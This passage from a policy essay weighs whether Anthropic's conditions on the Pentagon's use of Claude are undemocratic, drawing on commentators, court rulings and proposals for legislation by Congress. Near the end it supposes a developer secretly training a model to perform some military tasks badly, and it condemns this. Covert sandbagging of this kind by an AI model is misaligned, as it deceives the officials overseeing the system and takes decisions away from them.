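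Patel replies that AI resembles the industrial revolution more than a bomb. Industry also produced terrible weapons, and free societies restricted those weapons without giving the government control of every factory. He also points out that the Pentagon could sign a voluntary contract with one of Anthropic's competitors. But he concedes that if only one organization could ever build unbeatable robot armies, it should not be a private company. He and Smith therefore disagree mainly about how many companies will have the strongest models. The Pentagon's success in replacing Claude supports Patel so far.

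### Declining, attaching conditions and cutting off

A supplier can decline a military contract, attach conditions to one, or cut off a system that the military already uses. Critics who call Anthropic undemocratic often treat these three powers as the same thing.

Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to a company declining a contract. AFPI, which supported the Pentagon in court, accepts it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), writes that "neither side gets to conscript the other." The army can still do everything it could do before a company declined, so the company isn't commanding it. Wiblin argues that a country isn't democratic if the state can force people to work on projects they oppose and crush them if they refuse.

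Wiblin's claim is a little too strong, because democracies do compel people. They collect taxes and can order companies to fill defense contracts, and the United States has drafted soldiers. But the draft law exempted conscientious objectors. The exemption covered only individuals who opposed all war, so it is only a loose precedent for a company that objects to two uses of its product. It does show that Congress thought the freedom to refuse was worth protecting even in wartime.

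A good reason to protect developers' freedom to refuse is that governments have usually needed many people's help to do something terrible. Patel gives the example of the East German border guards who refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall in 1989. If AI systems take over the work of guards and analysts, far fewer people will be able to refuse, and developers will be among those who still can. But it would be unwise to let a country's freedom depend on a few executives.

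Luckey objects mainly to conditions on use. Rozenshtein shares some of his concern, and wouldn't want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. But he thinks Anthropic may insist on its conditions and the Pentagon may buy from someone else. A government that accepts a condition has made its own decision, and Ball notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations accepted Anthropic's. Wiblin suggests that a defense secretary might welcome such limits as protection against a less scrupulous successor. This is slightly troubling for democracy, since one official would be restricting the next without a vote in Congress, but the successor can avoid those limits by changing suppliers, as Hegseth did.

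Rozenshtein also asks people who instinctively side with Anthropic to imagine that in 2029 xAI refuses to let a new president use its models to process asylum claims or enforce civil rights. Someone who thinks that president should be free to drop xAI has to accept that Hegseth was free to drop Anthropic. Likewise, someone who thinks Hegseth was right to blacklist Anthropic has to let that president blacklist xAI.

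The power to cut off a system already in use is the hardest to defend, because soldiers may be relying on it. Patel's objection is important here, though a contract can require enough notice for the military to switch to another system. Anthropic never asked for the power to cut off the military suddenly.

The government also has powers beyond those of a customer, and Judge Lin's ruling depended partly on that distinction. Courts give the government extra leeway to respond to what its employees and contractors say, because it has work to get done. Lin held that the measures against Anthropic went beyond a customer's choices, partly because they made a public example of the company to deter others. The argument from democracy supports the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers, but it doesn't by itself justify punishing one for the terms it offers.

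The D.C. Circuit was more worried about judges overstepping. When it refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war. In October, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, asked the court to reconsider its later ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favor. If they are right, a supplier can attach conditions only as long as the government tolerates them.

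### What Congress has and hasn't decided

Luckey and Michael appeal to elected leaders, but as Rosen points out, the demand for "any lawful use" came from a memo by Hegseth. Congress never voted on it. DefenseScoop (2026) describes a policy vacuum in which general Pentagon guidance takes the place of statutes, so agencies and companies must interpret the rules themselves. Michael's appeal to what Congress had passed therefore relied largely on the absence of a prohibition.

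That matters most for surveillance. Patel notes that the Constitution doesn't protect data that Americans share with their banks, phone carriers or email providers. Until recently, no agency had enough staff to read it all. Patel estimates that a model could now examine a frame every ten seconds from each of the country's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the cost to fall tenfold each year. The estimate is rough, but the lawmakers who wrote the current rules clearly weren't thinking about surveillance on this scale. Even Thompson, who opposes Anthropic's position, accepts that many supposed safeguards were just the effort that surveillance used to take.

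Congress has considered purchased data, though. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying much of it without a court order, but the Senate never took up the bill. The bill could count as unfinished legislation or as a failed proposal. If it counts as failed, Anthropic was seeking by contract what the bill's supporters could not get through Congress, and the charge that the company was bypassing democracy has some force.

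The executive branch has a lot of freedom to decide what existing law means. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court approved the program, and the public learned of it from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. A supplier that defers to the law may therefore be deferring to an interpretation that voters have never seen.

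Rosen sees the dispute as a failure of governance that began before this administration and will outlast it. Companies wrote usage policies because no institution had set adequate rules. She thinks contracts are a poor substitute, since they give the public only the protections a company happened to ask for. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's forbid mass surveillance of foreigners. In Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, militaries already use systems that suggest targets for a human to approve, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover these systems. OpenAI also negotiated its safeguards quickly and in private, without oversight from Congress.

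Sanders and Schneier advise against trusting either Anthropic or the Pentagon to act in the public interest. They think Amodei's stand was mostly posturing that helps Anthropic sell itself as the trustworthy AI company. They also think the Pentagon can reasonably want products without ethical guardrails, since it regularly buys weapons. A limit adopted for marketing can still be a good one, but the company may drop it once it stops being good for business. Google's promise not to build weapons lasted less than seven years.

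Commentators with different views of Anthropic mostly agree that Congress should set the limits. Thompson wants new laws and stronger oversight, and Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, also argues that legislators should decide. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, what developers must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon has to report. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Sanders and Schneier also want stronger legal protections for suppliers.

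Patel wants laws too, but only narrow ones against particular destructive uses and against government use of AI for surveillance. He fears that an administration would abuse a general power to regulate AI. It might, for instance, call a model dangerous because the model refuses unconstitutional orders. The treatment of Anthropic under a law written for supply chain threats makes that fear fairly reasonable. None of the proposals that Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews had become law by early December.

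### What a supplier may do without a law

Until Congress acts, a supplier that attaches conditions can respond to the democratic objection by stating them before the military comes to depend on the product, defining them clearly enough that officers can apply them without calling the company, and promising a long handover if the customer leaves. It should not hide its conditions. A developer that secretly trained a model to do some military tasks badly would be taking a decision away from elected leaders, and officials who didn't know about it couldn't respond by choosing another supplier.

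Anthropic did fairly well by these standards. Its two limits were in its terms from the beginning, and it helped with the handover, but its definitions were less satisfactory. Publishing the contract terms, as far as secrecy allowed, would also have let legislators and voters judge them.

A new law could change what Anthropic may reasonably ask for. If Congress openly debated the analysis of purchased data about Americans and voted to allow it, Amodei could no longer argue that the law had not caught up with AI. Anthropic could still decline the work as a matter of conscience, but it would have a weaker case for selling Claude to the Pentagon while forbidding a use Congress had just approved, unless it thought the law violated the Constitution.
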